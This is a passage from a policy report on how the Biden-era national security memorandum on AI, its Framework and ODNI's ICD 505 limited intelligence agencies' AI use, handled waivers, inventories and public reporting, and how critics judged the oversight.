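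Feldman proposes lighter rules for models that demonstrably do not memorise or reveal personal information. ICD 505's rules on marking classified output already worked similarly. The lawyers were supposed to review their guidance every six months, but no revision has become public. It is unclear whether Trump's rescission of "associated guidance" covered the lawyers' guidance. The Attorney General's guidelines would apply either way, because their authority comes from Executive Order 12333.

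### How far the limits bound agencies

Critics thought the prohibited list was weaker than it looked. In comments to Just Security, a law and policy site, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights. An agency can usually find another reason to watch a protester. Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long used such reasons to get around similar restrictions. Experts convened for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found some of the bans too narrow, though that group included Patel and Toomey.

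All nine bans also depended on an agency's "intent or purpose". An agency whose badly trained model disadvantaged an ethnic group by accident did not break the rule, which applied only if it meant to do so. The required bias checks partly addressed accidental bias, but only for high-impact and personnel uses.

Some of the bans added little to existing rules. Two of them barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people, which was already illegal. The ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons restated longstanding policy. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official described the prohibitions as "not surprising". But the limits on emotion detection, biometric inference and unlabelled AI reports were more specific. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of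 Rights, told Just Security that the documents went well beyond what was strictly required.

Waivers were probably the more serious weakness. The chief AI officer had to oversee compliance, but also to remove barriers to AI and advocate its benefits. The Framework also let this officer carry out the independent evaluation. One person could therefore promote a tool, evaluate it and excuse it from a safeguard. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, warned that intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework". Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, wanted the National Security Council to lead reviews of high-impact operations, with a high bar for any waiver. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) also found no clear requirement for independent oversight.

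Toomey also criticised the memorandum for giving people no notice that AI had affected them and no means of redress. The Framework offered a version of both to federal employees, but not to travellers whom the same kind of tool labelled security threats.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Just Security that the categories needed constant review to avoid unduly limiting useful applications, since China would not respect American restrictions. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum struck a good balance between clear limits and rapid adoption.

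The drafters' main reply was that clear limits would speed up adoption. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, the speech launching the memorandum, Biden's national security adviser said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that early safety standards had allowed trains to run faster (Sullivan, 2024). On the press call, an official said agencies experimented less when they did not know what the rules allowed, but gave no example.

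This is a reasonable defence of having rules, especially specific ones. An analyst can easily tell whether a report carries a warning. Wording such as "unacceptable impediment" is much less clear, and the argument about speed is not a reason to let the official responsible for adoption decide what it means. The drafters also promised to update the Framework regularly as problems emerged, but any change had to go through a committee of deputies at the National Security Council, and Biden's officials had less than three months left in office.

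## How agencies had to list their uses of AI, and who saw the lists

The Framework required each agency to make a yearly list of its high-impact uses of AI, meaning those allowed only with extra safeguards. The list went to the President's national security adviser. ICD 505 added two records that stayed inside the intelligence community. The public was supposed to get a yearly count of waivers and whatever the agencies' civil liberties officers could release. A search found no such count, and found only one intelligence agency's report that describes work on the Framework.

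### The inventory and the registry

Each entry in the Framework's inventory had to describe the use, its purpose and intended benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing them. Agencies also had to list uses for which they had waived a safeguard. The Framework set no date for the first inventory and left detailed instructions to department heads, so lists from different departments may have been hard to compare.

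The inventory requirement covered only high-impact uses. A tool that helped decide promotions belonged to the separate category for federal personnel, so an agency had to list it only if it was also high-impact.

ICD 505, ODNI's directive, used different wording. It required each element to keep an inventory of uses and systems "under AI use restriction", together with its waivers. The Framework had listed prohibited, high-impact and personnel uses under the heading "AI Use Restrictions", so this inventory probably did have to include the promotion tool. Each element gave its inventory to the IC chief AI officer only on request.

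The directive also required a central registry of AI models. The IC chief AI officer had to designate the registry and decide what an entry should contain. Every element had to register every model the directive covered, even those that did only harmless work. Staff across the community could search the registry, though elements could put especially sensitive models in separate registries. It is unclear whether ODNI ever designated a registry.

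Suppose an agency uses one language model to translate foreign newspapers, write up meetings and flag travellers as possible terrorists. The registry has a single entry for the model, and that entry might not mention travellers. The inventories list the flagging of travellers but not the translation or the meeting notes. If engineers find a flaw in the model, officials need the registry to learn which agencies have the model, and the inventories to learn where the flaw could do serious harm. ICD 505 did not require anyone to link the registry to the inventories.

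The opposite could happen with free public tools, because only the directive's risk rules applied to them. An agency did not have to register an unmodified public chatbot, but it did have to list any high-impact use of it in its inventory.

Neither record had to include how many people a tool affected or how often it was wrong. None of these rules required a list of ordinary uses, such as the newspaper translation.

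### How a waiver travelled

In the earlier invented example of an insider-threat tool, a chief AI officer who waived realistic testing for three months would have told the agency's leaders immediately. Within three days, the officer would also have sent the scope of the waiver, its justification and the supporting evidence to the department head and the national security adviser. The Director of National Intelligence may combine reports from several elements into one.

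Under ICD 505, the waiver also goes to the IC chief AI officer and ODNI's civil liberties officer. None of the recipients has to approve it. The Framework requires another notice within three days if the chief AI officer revokes the waiver, and ICD 505 requires the same if the agency renews it. A waiver that the agency keeps renewing comes up for review every year.

Finally, the Director had to publish an unclassified report each year with the total number of waivers in the intelligence community and the number still active. By then the three-month waiver has probably expired, so it counts only toward the total. The Framework did not require the report to name the tool or the missing safeguard.

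The Secretary of Defense had to publish a similar count for the Pentagon. The NSA and several other elements belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and the Framework did not specify which count should include their waivers.

### The civil liberties officers' reports

Details of waivers were supposed to appear in a different report. Section 803 of a 2007 law requires privacy and civil liberties officers at many national security agencies to report on their work at least once a year to the agency's head and to committees of Congress. The Framework required these officers to include every waiver, with its scope, justification and evidence, as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed.

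The officers, or other oversight officials, also had to report to the agency's head at least yearly on how they were overseeing AI. The agency had to publish as much of this report as secrecy and the law allowed. Where the report concerned privacy or civil liberties, it was supposed to be included in existing reports, such as the section 803 report. ICD 505 did not require anyone to publish the yearly report that ODNI's civil liberties officer gave the Director.

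### What agencies made public

The CIA's *803 Report* (2026), which covers 2025, is the best evidence of an intelligence agency working with the Framework. The agency's privacy and civil liberties office made AI governance a priority that year. It advised on the CIA's AI policy and was consulted on the agency's compliance with the Framework and with OMB's civilian rules.

The report mentions no waivers, and it has no classified annex that could list them. The CIA may have granted none, or its civil liberties office may have decided that any details would expose sources and methods. The report does give figures for privacy and civil liberties complaints, 14 from inside the agency and three from the public, so a line saying that there were no waivers would have fit.

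ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025) covers 2024. Beieler was chief AI officer for most of that year, and the office advised his newly formed council, drawing on the intelligence community's existing AI ethics principles. The report doesn't mention waivers either, but agencies didn't have to start applying the safeguards until almost four months after 2024 ended, so ODNI's report for 2025 would be a better place to look for them.

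A search for the waiver count found ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which covers surveillance powers rather than waivers. At least one count should have been due, because agencies had to apply the safeguards from April 2025 and the Framework remained in force until June 2026. ODNI may have published the figure somewhere hard to find, or it may not have published it.

Department heads also had to keep public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories of AI use they added to those in the Framework, with classified annexes where needed. It is unclear whether any department added one.

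The Pentagon said publicly in its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it had no waivers to report under OMB's civilian policy, which has different rules from the Framework. It was also building an internal inventory and writing guidance on the safeguards in both that policy and the memorandum. The statement doesn't show whether the Pentagon later waived any of the Framework's safeguards.

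In December 2024, an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were at an early stage of using AI in intelligence work, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*. Neither agency had to apply the Framework's safeguards yet, so the audit's timing also limits what it can show.

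A search found no inventories or waiver records released under freedom of information law. The ACLU (2024) asked for NSA studies of AI in March 2024 and then sued for them. According to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*, the records it wanted included a 2022 evaluation of the NSA's use of AI and several planning documents from 2023 onwards. That request came before the Framework, so even a complete victory might not produce an inventory made under the Framework.

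Agencies never had to publish their inventories, so the absence of public ones is weak evidence about whether they complied. The missing waiver count is more troubling because its purpose was to be made public.

### What civilian agencies had to publish

Civilian agencies had to disclose much more. The Trump administration issued OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) while the Framework was still in force. It required these agencies to send OMB their inventories by 22 December 2025 and post public versions by 28 January 2026.

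| | The Framework | OMB's guidance for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the inventory | High-impact uses on national security systems | Nearly all uses, including pilots and tools in development |
| Who received it | The national security adviser | OMB, with a version for the public |
| Deadline for reporting a waiver | Three days | 30 days |
| What the public learned about waivers | Yearly totals, plus any details in civil liberties reports | A summary of each waiver and the reason for it |

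Agencies could group 20 routine kinds of use, such as sorting email or drafting documents, in their reports unless a particular use was high-impact. For a high-impact tool in full service, the agency had to report whether it had tested the tool, whether anyone had reviewed the tool independently, and whether people could appeal its results.

An agency could leave a use out of the public version if disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking. If it withheld uses that had waivers, it still had to publish how many there were and how many safeguards it had waived for each.

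None of these requirements applied to the intelligence community, because the guidance excluded both AI in national security systems and any AI used within the intelligence community. The second exclusion went further than secrecy required. For example, a CIA tool for booking meeting rooms might run on an ordinary office system that the Framework didn't cover, and it would still be exempt from the civilian inventory. Of these records, probably only ICD 505's registry had to include the tool's underlying model.

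The Pentagon was exempt from the civilian inventory, but all of it except its intelligence elements still had to publish summaries of waivers under the civilian rules. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told Just Security that the public did not know which programmes came under which set of rules, and so could not begin to judge the protections.

### The argument over outside oversight

Ashley Deeks, the former White House lawyer, calls national security AI a "double black box" because its algorithms are hard to understand and agencies use them in secret. She thought officials working in secret should have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". She noted that the memorandum required several reports to the President or the national security adviser, but none to Congress. She said the new AI boards inside government might be enough, but she still wanted Congress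 and close allies to find out how agencies were carrying out the memorandum.

The Framework partly met Patel's objection, because section 803 reports go to Congress and had to include waivers. But it did not require anyone to send Congress the inventory, so a high-impact tool with all its safeguards in place might never appear in a report to Congress. Patel also warned that past civil liberties reports had often been "sanitized", with little detail. The CIA's report for 2025 gives her warning some support, since its passages on AI are brief.

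One argument for internal reporting is that a public list of high-impact tools could help a foreign spy avoid them. Another is that oversight already exists. The Framework directed officials with oversight duties to continue them under existing law, and agencies must already keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities. The memorandum did not stop those committees from asking for an inventory.

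Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the full inventory, but it hardly justifies withholding the total number of uses or keeping the inventory from committees that regularly handle classified information. The intelligence community already publishes figures on more sensitive work. For example, the FBI searched for Americans' information in data from one foreign surveillance programme 7,413 times in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

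The existing overseers were also weaker than this argument assumes. Patel and the ACLU's Patrick Toomey wanted a role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Toomey complained that neither the memorandum nor the Framework mentioned the board. In 2025 the CIA answered the board's requests for information on surveillance. But the board lacked a quorum by September of that year, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it had only one member in April 2026.

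Patel also had doubts about internal offices. She said the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office and privacy office had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling because they had weak powers and little support from leaders. She wanted some of the technical experts agencies were hiring for AI to work full-time on oversight.

In the act of December 2025, Congress required intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). That could help fill one gap in the earlier records, which did not have to include error rates. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the section as a high-level overview of how to manage the risks. One of those risks is that a model misreads a foreign language and flags the wrong person as a threat.

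The rescission of June 2026 left the tracking requirement in place but ended the Framework's inventory and waiver count. NSPM-11 also has one-year waivers, which agencies must report to the national security adviser and the President's science adviser. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), these waivers apply to the memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, not to safeguards on AI.
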